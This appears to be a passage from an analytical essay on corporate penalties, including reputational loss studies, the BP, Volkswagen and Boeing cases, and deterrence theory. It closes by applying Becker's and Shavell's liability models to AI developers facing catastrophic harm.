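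In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly concluded from 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000 that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law. They measured each company's abnormal return over two days around the first press report. It averaged −1.69% when the press reported an allegation and −1.58% when it reported formal charges. For 148 of the violations, they also knew what the company had to pay. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average compliance or clean-up bill was $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars.

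In the cases with known penalties, Karpoff and colleagues found that the legal bill averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while shareholders lost only 0.62%. The gap probably arises because some of the first press reports were of settlements, and by then investors may already have known about the violation and marked the shares down. Without the settlement cases, the reputational loss was about 20.5% of the fall in value, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If shares in the remaining cases fell by about 1.6%, the reputational loss was about a third of 1% of the company's value.

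Shares also fell further on the first news at companies that later paid larger fines or damages. This suggests that investors were forecasting the legal bill. But the size of the fall was unrelated to clean-up costs, which is odd, because clean-up usually cost several times as much as the fine. Perhaps investors had expected the company to pay for much of that work anyway.

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine give more detail on how precise the comparison is in the 1999 forerunner of this study. Most of their cases were modest. International Paper, for example, paid a $990,000 fine for air pollution from a mill in Maine and agreed to spend $4.2 million on equipment to control it. In the 35 cases where the first report was of an allegation or a charge and the actual penalty was known, shareholders lost 1.55% on average, and the penalty came to 1.70% of the company's value.

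The two numbers are close, but with only 35 cases, the difference between them is uncertain. The reported test statistic of 0.16 implies a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points on the difference. A 95% confidence interval for the reputational loss would therefore run from about −2% to +1.7% of the company's value, so the loss could have been zero or as large as the legal penalty. The researchers also left out lawyers' fees and any profit the company lost by obeying the law. Subtracting those would make the reputational loss smaller.

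Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 study and got the same result for the original period. They then applied the method to newer violations, for which shares fell by less and the average reputational loss was again insignificant. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

In *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a student thesis on violations from 1980 to 2016, Brady (2018) suggests that the falls became smaller because investors were paying more attention and new violations surprised them less. He thinks companies might still suffer reputational penalties in the long term. A simpler possible explanation is that investors mainly mark a company down for its legal bill, and that bill has become a smaller part of the company's value.

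In *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, Jones and Rubin (2001) looked for reputational losses after 73 harmful environmental events at oil and electric power companies, reported in the Wall Street Journal between 1970 and 1992. The standard account predicts no such losses, because the events created ill will but did not make the companies' products worse or break their understandings with workers and suppliers. Overall, share prices did not react significantly. Jones and Rubin conclude that companies are punished only for harming their customers or suppliers.

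However, few American households could choose their electricity supplier in those years, so most customers of the power companies could not have left. The oil companies are a better test, since their customers could easily buy petrol elsewhere. The study also relies on the same kind of press reports as the work by Karpoff and his co-authors and covers many of the same years, so it is not fully independent of that work.

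### British penalties announced all at once

Armour and colleagues began their British study with 341 enforcement statements by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange. Of these, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40 after dropping 28 because the news had come out early, seven because the statement gave no figure for compensation, and eight because the company had changed owners or had other news at the same time.

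In 26 of the cases the company had wronged customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products or by being late to publish important news. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders. The averages, as a percentage of the company's market value, were:

| | Customers or investors wronged | Outsiders wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
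| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Abnormal return after adding back these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

At a company worth £1 billion, the first column implies that shareholders lost £26 million on news of a £3 million payment. In an American case, much of the other £23 million might reflect fear of a larger fine or of lawsuits. Because the British statements gave the final penalty, the researchers could more confidently attribute the £23 million to reputation. Using one announcement also let them measure returns over three days instead of adding up months of news.

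The rise in the second column is not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse, such as harm to customers. The difference between the two columns is significant, and fines cannot explain it, because fines were larger when outsiders were the victims. The pattern held when the researchers put most of the excluded cases back in.

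To rule out lost profits as the explanation, Armour and colleagues compared the reputational losses from wrongs that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with those from wrongs that did not, such as carelessness with customers' data. The losses did not differ significantly.

Their best-known figure, a reputational loss about nine times the financial penalty, counts only fines and is an average across all 40 cases. The reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value and the fine 0.15%. With compensation included, payments averaged 0.27%, and the ratio falls to about five. The average also doesn't describe the typical case of harm to outsiders, for which companies suffered no detectable market penalty.

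The 14 cases are also very different from an oil spill. They involved weak checks against money laundering, trading meant to move a share price, and failures to report trades in other companies' shares. The victims are hard to identify, and there are no pictures of dead birds or grieving families. Most customers of a bank probably never hear that it reported some trades incorrectly, and those who do have little reason to be angry. Recca expected stigma to grow with national news coverage, so these cases hardly test his argument. But they show that investors can ignore a public finding of wrongdoing when the company's own customers and investors are unharmed.

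### False accounts as a comparison

Market penalties can be enormous when a company has deceived the people who trade with it. Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts from 1978 to 2002. On average these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. The researchers divided the loss into three parts:

- 24.5% of it, or about 9 percentage points, corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated;
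- 8.8%, or about 3 points, was for expected legal penalties, including settlements with shareholders;
- 66.6%, or about 25 points, was reputational loss.

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The loss was larger for companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers or suppliers rely on but could not easily enforce in court. This fits the standard account of market penalties.

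The same basic subtraction leaves a large remainder for false accounts and almost none for pollution, a difference too large for the method alone to explain. But the estimate of 7.5 is less reliable than the British figures, because the researchers had to add up returns over several announcements. Armour and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith of a large sample of corporate lawsuits. It found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included many less serious cases.

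### Toxic releases and companies with a green image

Some researchers have found that investors punish environmental harm more than these results suggest. In a VoxEU column, Capelle-Blancard and Laguna describe their study of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world from 1990 to 2005. The owners' shares fell about 1.3% over the first two days. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a further loss of about $1 billion. Companies with poor environmental and safety records also lost more.

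Shareholders lost more after accidents that released toxic chemicals than after accidents that did not, even when people had died in the accidents without a release. The difference kept growing, and after six months it had reached about 12% of the company's value.

Toxic releases often harm third parties, since the chemicals can drift beyond the factory fence, but they also give neighbours grounds to sue and regulators grounds to impose a clean-up. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna suggest that investors were slow to react because they did not yet know the legal consequences. The study did not subtract the eventual legal bills, so the 12% loss it found could be mostly legal costs, as BP's was, and may not be evidence against the standard account. The 12% also comes from a six-month window, in which chance movements are much larger than over two days.

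The figure of $164 million per casualty is harder to explain by compensation alone, because it is several times what American juries awarded for each of the Boeing passengers whose cases went to trial. However, an explosion that kills more people usually also destroys more of the plant, and shareholders lose that production too, so the number of casualties may partly be a proxy for the size of the explosion.

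Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, studied how American investors reacted to Wall Street Journal reports about listed companies' environmental conduct from 1980 to 2009. Shares fell on news of harm to the environment, and the falls grew larger over the period. Flammer argues that environmental responsibility had become a norm, so companies that violated it risked losing customers and business partners.

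Flammer's evidence of growing pressure includes a rise in the number of federal environmental laws and amendments, from about 70 in the early 1980s to roughly 120 in the early 2000s. This is another possible cause, because more law can mean larger expected penalties, and Flammer lists legal and clean-up costs among the reasons investors should react. She also compares Exxon's shares, which dipped only slightly after the Exxon Valdez spill, with BP's, which roughly halved. But BP faced a far larger legal bill, which accounts for most of its loss.

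Brady and colleagues found the opposite trend, with smaller falls in their newer sample. The two results may be compatible, because the researchers chose events differently and Flammer's data stop in 2009. Even so, it is hard to conclude from this evidence that investors have steadily become harsher towards polluters.

*Environmental Penalties and Green Talk*, a 2025 conference paper by De Amicis and Falconieri, provides the most recent evidence. It examines 1,705 environmental violations between 2012 and 2022 at American facilities belonging to 338 listed companies. Share prices fell significantly over the three days around the announcement of a penalty, and fell more for companies investors regarded as environmentally responsible. Chief executives also talked less about the environment on calls with analysts just before a penalty became public, which suggests they were worried about how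 it would look.

De Amicis and Falconieri see their results as a sign of both reputational and financial risk, but a fall in the share price alone doesn't show how much is due to each. Subtracting the recorded fines would still leave some legal costs in the remainder, because their penalty data often omit the cost of repairs that regulators order.

De Amicis and Falconieri found that a good environmental record made a company's shares fall further after bad news. This also conflicts with Flammer's result. She found that such a record protected the shares, much as BP's green advertising seems to have protected its petrol stations. If De Amicis and Falconieri's result holds up, investors may be reacting to a broken promise. Some will have bought the shares because the company seemed clean, which would make them second parties whom the company had misled. An investor who sells for that reason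 is punishing the company for deceiving him, which the standard account can easily explain.

### The three disasters beside the averages

The table compares the many-company averages with the three ledgers. Each number is a percentage of the company's market value before the news. The reputational losses for pollution and false accounts come from the calculations above, and legal payments are before tax.

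| Case | Legal payments | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| American environmental violations, 1980–2000 | 2.26% | About 0.3%, not significant |
| British financial wrongs against outsiders | 0.19% | None detected |
| British financial wrongs against customers or investors | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| American false accounts | About 3% | About 25% |
| BP | About 36% | 0% to 9% |
| Volkswagen | About 41% | 0% to several per cent |
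| Boeing, grounding counted as market | About 1% | 4% to 32% |
| Boeing, grounding counted as regulatory | About 9% | 4% to 32% |

BP fits the pattern for polluters, with a legal penalty much larger than any plausible reputational loss. But as a share of the company's value, its legal bill was about sixteen times the average in the environmental sample. The many-company studies mostly cover offences that a large company can pay for out of a few weeks' profit, so they are weak evidence of how customers and investors would respond to a catastrophe.

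Researchers also tend to remove the extreme cases, because a few huge numbers can distort an average. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine excluded five from one comparison, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Union Carbide's shares lost about 30% in the first month, according to the studies that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna reviewed, and Exxon's lost about 12% in the month after the Exxon Valdez spill. Both falls partly reflect the legal bills investors expected.

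Boeing looks more like the companies that wronged their customers. Its reputational loss may have been larger than its legal payments, as the standard account predicts when a product is dangerous to the airlines that buy it.

Volkswagen fits this pattern less well. It had deceived millions of customers, and a reputational loss as large as those that followed false accounts would have cost it about €20 billion beyond the legal bill. Subtracting the legal bill from the fall in its market value leaves at most several billion. One possible reason is that investors who learn a company's accounts were false can't trust any of its figures, whereas Volkswagen's customers had learned about one kind of engine. But a reputational loss of 2.31%, the British average for companies that wronged customers or investors, would have been only €1.8 billion. That could easily have gone unnoticed, because analysts'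 forecasts of Volkswagen's legal bill differed by more than €50 billion.

### What share prices leave out

A short event window misses losses that investors recognise slowly. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine looked for such losses in 64 of their cases by measuring how share prices reacted to a second newspaper report. Shares fell by a further 0.37%, which was not significant, so the first reaction seemed to have captured most of the damage. But this check covers only days with another report, so it would miss the damage to a company that gradually lost customers or found it harder each year to get permission for a new plant. A longer window can include such losses, but it adds much more noise.

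Legal penalties can keep changing long after a study ends. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine included the Exxon Valdez spill, but counted only the damages reported by 1991. In 1994 a jury awarded $5.3 billion, including $5 billion in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to about $0.5 billion. Anyone subtracting the legal penalty from the 1989 fall in Exxon's market value has to decide which of these sums investors expected.

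These studies leave out harm that never comes to light. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found about 40% as many enforcement actions over false accounts as companies that publicly corrected their accounts. If half of the corrections were innocent, the authorities would have caught about 80% of the offenders. The researchers call this a very rough estimate, and it leaves out companies that neither corrected their accounts nor attracted an investigation. There is no comparable list of corrections for pollution.

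Relying on press coverage narrows the sample further. The asset manager Mirova, which has summarised the 2005 study, points out that using one newspaper favours newsworthy cases. It adds that the data predate social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which may have increased reputational losses since. Wehrly searched newer press reports. Many of the polluters he found were towns and cities, according to his 2016 progress report, *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*. Event studies cannot include these or privately owned companies, because they have no share price.

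Subtracting one penalty from the other also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that they interact because people judge a company partly by the circumstances in which it broke the law. A company that pollutes when it risks a ruinous fine may seem more reckless than one that pollutes when the fine is trivial. Changing the legal penalty could then change the reputational loss too, so a small loss under one set of laws would not guarantee a small one under another.

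Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the punishment was large enough. Suppose a company pays $10 million for a spill and loses nothing in reputation. That is too much if the spill did $5 million of harm and such spills always come to light, and far too little if it did $500 million of harm, but the share price could fall by the same amount in both cases. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine acknowledge a version of this problem. The polluters they studied may have lost little reputation because the violations did little harm on average, in which case the fines were higher than necessary.

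## Whether penalties changed later conduct

A share price can show how much a company lost, but not whether anyone behaved better afterwards. A penalty might make both the company and its rivals more careful. Governments may also change the rules after a disaster, which can make an industry safer even if the fines deter no one.

### BP's record before 2010

BP had already paid for two other disasters when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 2011 report on the spill, follows the company's safety record from 2000. In two weeks that year, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a refinery fire. The British safety regulator found weaknesses in safety management, and BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from the accidents.

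BP had a near miss in November 2003, when a gas line ruptured on its Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded the platform with methane. It was a windy day and nothing ignited the gas. In 1988 a blown gas line had led to explosions that killed 167 people on another company's platform, Piper Alpha. BP admitted that it had let pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine.

On 23 March 2005, a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killing 15 contractors and injuring more than 170 other people. The vapour had escaped from 1950s-era equipment that BP had considered eliminating in 2002 but kept, partly because of cost. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007), BP admitted that since 1999 the refinery had lacked or ignored several legally required safety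 procedures. BP had also put the contractors' trailers close to the vent stack, although it knew of earlier releases. A year after the explosion, a badly maintained BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked about 200,000 gallons of oil onto the tundra, possibly for up to five days before anyone noticed.

For these two accidents BP paid or agreed to spend:

- $21 million in penalties to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, which was then OSHA's largest penalty ever;
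- a $50 million criminal fine for Texas City;
- $20 million in the Alaskan criminal case, of which $12 million was a fine;
- an estimated $265 million on repairs and studies at the refinery, as a condition of its probation;
- $1.6 billion to victims of the explosion by 2007, according to International Business Times' *BP to pay $373 million in fines in U.S. cases*.

That comes to about $2 billion, including only $83 million in fines and OSHA penalties. In 2010 ProPublica calculated that an $87 million fine equalled about 31 hours of BP's profit. At that rate, BP earned $2 billion in profit in about a month.

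BP's Alaskan subsidiary began three years of probation in November 2007, according to WaterTech Online's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act* (2007). The refinery subsidiary was also on probation, and the Center for Public Integrity reported in August 2010 that prosecutors could still ask a court to revoke it. BP therefore had a recent conviction, court supervision and another large bill for compensating victims when it drilled the well that blew out.

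### Why the earlier penalties did not prevent the spill

Even at Texas City, BP did not fix everything it had promised to. Its 2005 settlement with OSHA gave it until September 2009 to correct the hazards at the refinery. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* lists 270 failures to correct them, including 29 duplicates, and 439 new wilful violations. Four more workers had died there in separate accidents since the explosion. BP paid $50.6 million in August 2010 for the uncorrected hazards, but denied that it had broken the agreement. The U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, acknowledged that BP had made some improvements.

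The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that BP measured and rewarded personal safety without giving process safety the same attention (*Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, 2016). Personal safety means preventing falls, sprains and other injuries to individual workers, while process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but a manager could meet the company's safety targets while the danger of an explosion grew.

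After Texas City, an independent panel made the same criticism, and an expert then tracked BP's progress at its American refineries. In his report for 2009, he said BP had closed significant gaps and met almost all of that year's milestones but still had much to do. BP's offshore business apparently learned less. According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP had a procedure for reducing the risk of major accidents but did not apply it to the Deepwater Horizon. Six weeks before the explosion, the crew was slow to react when oil or gas entered the same well, and BP did not use its incident-reporting system to look for the underlying causes.

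BP's record does not show that a much larger penalty would have failed to change its conduct. The $2 billion was only about 3% of what the Gulf spill later cost, and a board that expected to lose $65 billion might have asked harder questions. But it would still have had to know what to ask, and at the time of the blowout none of BP's independent directors had a professional background in offshore drilling. The injury figures they saw were also reassuring.

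BP has had no spill of similar size since 2010, but this is weak evidence that it changed. Suppose the company had a one-in-30 chance of such a spill every year, and did nothing to reduce it. Then:

chance of no such spill in 16 years = (29/30)¹⁶ ≈ 58%

Smaller accidents are more informative because they happen more often. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites its Toledo investigation when it warns about recurring failures, such as overfilled vessels, in a digest for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion.

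Boeing also paid a penalty and then failed to make the changes it had promised, and prosecutors found that it had breached its 2021 agreement. Volkswagen's later conduct is harder to judge because regulators had approved some of the software that courts have since found illegal.

### Other engine makers after Volkswagen

Volkswagen's punishment could deter only decisions that other companies made after the scandal broke in September 2015. All four manufacturers in the table allegedly began cheating before then, so the table separates those whose alleged cheating had almost ended by that date from those whose alleged cheating continued for years.

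| Company | Vehicles or engines in the United States | Model years | Continued well after September 2015? | Approximate cost of American settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler (Mercedes-Benz) | About 250,000 | 2009–2016 | No | $2.2 billion |
| Fiat Chrysler | About 100,000 | 2014–2016 | No, though it sold some 2016 models after that date | $1.1 billion |
| Cummins | 630,000 | 2013–2019 | Yes | $2 billion |
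| Hino | More than 110,000 | 2010–2019 | Yes, with sales until 2022 | $1.6 billion |

Cummins supplied diesel engines for Ram pickup trucks. EPA (2024) describes the company's $1.675 billion penalty as the largest civil penalty in any Clean Air Act case. The government alleged that the trucks contained defeat devices up to the 2019 model year, years after Volkswagen's cheating became public. It also alleged that another 330,000 trucks, from model years 2019 to 2023, had emission-control software that Cummins had not disclosed. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing and said its internal investigation had found no bad faith, according to FreightWaves' *Cummins will pay $1.675B fine for engine emissions violations*.

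Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, admitted a crime. It gave the EPA misleading or invented test results for more than a decade (EPA, *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*). The company first acknowledged in 2022 that it had falsified data as far back as 2003 (ABC News, *Toyota's truck division Hino to pay $1.6 billion*). In March 2025 a judge in Detroit fined it $521.76 million, ordered it to forfeit $1.087 billion more and banned it from importing its diesel engines into the United States for five years (Claims Journal (2025)).

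These two cases show that Volkswagen's punishment did not stop all the cheating already under way. They provide less evidence about whether it discouraged companies from starting. A company that was already cheating in 2015 could not stop without risking exposure. If Hino had suddenly submitted honest results, regulators might have asked why they differed from the old ones, and recalling the engines would have amounted to a confession. A larger penalty makes confessing more expensive, so it may encourage a company in this position to keep hiding its cheating.

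None of the four started using defeat devices or false test data after the scandal, which may be a sign of deterrence. But Hino's admission came about twelve years after its first affected American engines, and Cummins's settlement came about eleven years after its first affected trucks. A manufacturer that began cheating in 2018 might easily still be undetected in 2026.

The chance of getting caught did increase quickly. Soon after the Volkswagen disclosure, the EPA warned manufacturers that it would test vehicles in unpredictable ways that still resembled normal driving. The U.S. Justice Department says this programme led to the tests of the Ram trucks. EPA tests also exposed Hino, according to DieselNet's *Hino Motors reaches $1.6 billion US diesel emissions settlement* (2025).

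There is less evidence for the oil industry. Other oil companies' shares did not fall significantly after BP's spill, which suggests investors did not expect those companies to face much higher penalties or safety costs.

### Fines at American paper mills

The best evidence that penalties deter comes from a more ordinary kind of pollution, the waste that paper mills release into rivers. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had to report every month how much it discharged of two common pollutants: solid particles, and organic waste that uses up oxygen as it decays. Their data cover 1988 to 1996, and their main analysis uses 32,953 monthly readings from 1990 onwards.

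Over the whole period, the mills broke their limits 423 times and regulators issued 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed after a fine, both at the fined mill and at other mills under the same regulator. They allowed for each mill's size, earlier emissions and inspections, and for differences between states, years and seasons.

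In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64%. Mills exceeded their limits in about 12 of every 1,000 readings on average, so a 64% fall from that average would leave about four. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others in the state, which suggests that most of the benefit came from other managers learning that their regulator was willing to fine them. Earlier researchers had measured the response only at the punished company, so they would have missed most of the effect.

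The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by about 0.11%, which implies that doubling the fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

This is a surprisingly strong response to such small fines. They averaged about $2,700 across all 423 violations, an amount a large mill would hardly notice. Shimshack and Ward suggest that managers may also have feared bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator or harsher treatment next time.

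The estimate depends on 24 fines from eight regulators, so a few unusual cases could have changed it a lot. Regulators also tend to issue fines after a bad period, when violations might have fallen anyway, and a regulator that starts fining may be getting stricter in other ways. The controls should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all. Mills might also have hidden more pollution after a fine. To check for this, the researchers compared months when an inspector was present with months when none was, and found no sign of false reporting.

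The effect also faded. In the second year, the estimated reduction was about 27%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Managers seem to have needed a recent reminder, which regulators can provide when mills report their own discharges every month and violations are common. But Volkswagen hid its violations for years, and blowouts as large as BP's are too rare to provide regular reminders.

### Companies that offend again

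If a single penalty had a lasting effect, few companies would be penalized again. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) found that repeat offending by American public companies was rising. The repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value.

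That pattern could mean that fines are too small to worry a large company, but large companies also have more chances to offend. Suppose a company has 100 plants, and each has a 2% chance of a serious violation in any year. The chance that at least one plant offends is 87%. If a fine halves the risk at every plant, that chance falls only to 63%, so the company will probably offend again even though the fine prevented half of its expected violations. Counting repeat offenders therefore cannot show how well penalties work unless researchers also know how many violations the companies would have committed without the penalties.

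### What happened to the rules

Before the Gulf spill, American regulators asked offshore companies to adopt a safety management programme for drilling but did not require it. In October 2010 the government made such programmes compulsory, and a year later it set up a separate safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The previous agency had also collected revenue from the companies it supervised. The new bureau strengthened the programme rules in 2013 and proposed detailed rules for controlling wells in 2015.

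The U.S. Chemical Safety Board welcomed these efforts in 2016 but judged them inadequate to prevent another major accident. American rules required companies to carry out listed activities, such as identifying hazards, but not to show that they had reduced the risk to any particular level. British rules require companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The bureau's own audits suggested that many companies still did the minimum. Transocean told the Board that it had not used its more rigorous methods on the BP well because American rules did not require them.

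The bureau completed the well-control rules in April 2016. The first Trump administration loosened some of them in 2019, for example by dropping a requirement that the bureau approve the outside firms that check safety equipment. The Biden administration tightened parts of the rules again in 2023. Congress never removed the cap on damages, which inflation adjustments had raised from $75 million to about $168 million by 2023.

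European governments changed vehicle testing more fundamentally. Since September 2017 new car models have had to pass a test on real roads with portable instruments, much like those that exposed Volkswagen. Officials had been preparing this test before the scandal. Weeks after it broke, governments agreed that new models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and they later reduced this to 1.43 times. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. The next standards, Euro 7, apply to new car models from November 2026. The Commission had proposed a lower nitrogen-oxide limit for diesel cars, but Euro 7 keeps the existing one. In England, the High Court defined a defeat device narrowly in 2026, which made the old rules harder to enforce.

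Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve the individual Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf. The Act required all airliners certified more than two years after it passed to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by December 2022, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

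The FAA has relaxed some of its supervision too. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line. That may be a sensible use of inspectors, but it also means trusting Boeing again to certify some of its own planes.

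### Fear of penalties and learning from harm

Fear of being fined probably accounts for most of the benefit at the paper mills. A manager who heard about a neighbour's fine learned that the regulator was more likely to punish a violation, but learned nothing new about cleaning waste water.

The clearest improvements after the three disasters came mainly from learning. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors because investigators had found how one faulty sensor could bring down an aircraft. European regulators tested cars on the road because laboratory tests had failed. American regulators made offshore safety programmes compulsory because voluntary ones had not been enough. None of these changes required fining BP, Volkswagen or Boeing. Penalties still help to enforce the new rules, so the effects of learning and punishment can't be separated completely. But nobody has shown that the billions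 these companies paid did more to make their rivals careful than the new rules and tests did.

Fear of punishment can also make it harder to learn from an accident. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean shared less information with investigators because of the legal risk. Transocean resisted the Board's demands for documents until a court ruled against it in 2013. Some of the rig's crew refused to testify for fear of incriminating themselves, and gave evidence only at a trial in 2016. But the lawsuits over the spill brought out documents that earlier investigators had never seen.

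Learning from a disaster also takes time, and the same thing can happen again in the meantime. A second 737 MAX crashed while Boeing was still working on the software fix that the first crash had prompted.

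## Whether the threat of punishment can deter irreversible harm

BP, Volkswagen and Boeing are a poor sample for judging deterrence, because the threat of punishment failed in all three cases. If fear of a bill like BP's has stopped other oil companies from drilling carelessly, nobody can count the spills this prevented. The economic theory of deterrence helps because it sets out when a threat should work, even one that is never carried out.

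### How a penalty can work without anyone paying it

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. In his model, people offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose an offender gains Y from the offence, faces a penalty f and has a chance p of being convicted. Then:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

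where U is the value the offender places on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to Y − pf. A penalty therefore deters when its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the gain.

Suppose a carmaker could earn $2 billion by cheating in an emissions test. If its managers see a 50% chance of a $5 billion fine, the expected fine is $2.5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so they stay honest. If they think the chance is 10%, the expected fine falls to $0.5 billion, and the actual fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter them. In this model, deterrence depends on what managers believe beforehand, and Volkswagen says its people expected a manageable bill.

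Becker observed that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could raise the chance of conviction close to 1, set the penalty above the gain, and so cut offences "almost at will". It would then rarely have to punish anyone. He did not recommend this for every offence, because catching people is expensive. But where each offence does more harm than the offender gains, and enforcement costs nothing, his analysis implies that penalties should be high enough to stop all of them. An AI catastrophe easily meets the first condition, because the harm to the world would exceed anything a company could gain.

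A penalty equal to the harm also spares officials from having to decide which precautions a company needs. Becker makes this argument about monopolies. If courts charged companies for the harm their restrictive practices did, companies would drop any practice that cost others more than it earned, and nobody would have to identify those practices in advance. The same reasoning suits AI because developers usually know their own systems better than officials do. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it did would have a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. It might also delay a system that had passed every required test if its own engineers still distrusted it.

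The model can also account for offenders who escape. If courts convict only one offender in four, a fine of four times the harm keeps the expected penalty equal to the harm. Becker saw that a government might try to save money by catching few people and punishing them severely, but he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. He also reported that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction deters people more than the size of the punishment. The evidence from American paper mills fits that view, since the size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator fined anyone at all. A huge but very unlikely penalty may therefore deter less than its expected value suggests.

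### A company cannot lose more than it has

A burglar decides to steal, but BP did not decide to spill oil. It decided how much to spend on avoiding a spill. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled this kind of decision. A company spends x on care, and more care lowers p(x), the chance of an accident that does harm L. The best amount of care for society is the one that minimises

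x + p(x) × L

A company that had to pay for all the harm would choose the same amount. But a court can take only what the company has. Suppose its assets are y, which is less than L, and that it cares only about its average result. Under strict liability, where it must pay however careful it was, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, and Shavell mentions oil spills, explosions and drugs with harmful side effects as possible causes.

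Now take an AI developer with $1 trillion in assets and a system that might do $20 trillion of harm. Both figures are invented. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points a year:

value to society = 0.1% × $20 trillion = $20 billion a year

value to the company = 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

The company will skip the precaution if it costs more than $1 billion a year, although society would benefit from it at any cost up to $20 billion. This company will stop spending on care when another dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm. The same precaution would save a start-up with $1 billion in assets only $1 million a year. In Shavell's model, a company with few enough assets takes no care.

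Adding a market penalty would not close the gap. Customers could destroy the developer's value by leaving after a catastrophe, but a court might already have taken all of it. Courts and customers together cannot make shareholders lose more than the $1 trillion.

Limited assets also affect whether a company enters a dangerous business. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, suppose an AI system would earn its developer $10 billion a year, and that even the best precautions would leave a 0.1% yearly chance of the $20 trillion harm. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer counts only $1 billion of it and releases the system. Society would be better off without the system unless customers gain at least $10 billion a year beyond what they pay.

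The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company owes nothing if it took the care the court considers due. Suppose the precaution halves the yearly chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. It cuts the developer's expected liability by $1 billion a year under strict liability, but by the full $2 billion under negligence. The developer will therefore pay up to $2 billion a year for it under negligence, which is still only a tenth of what the precaution is worth to society.

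The negligence rule also works only if a court can say which precautions were required. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that known precautions are enough for advanced AI. He points out that making such systems safe is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer could follow the best current practice and still release something dangerous.

### When regulation does better than a lawsuit

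Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

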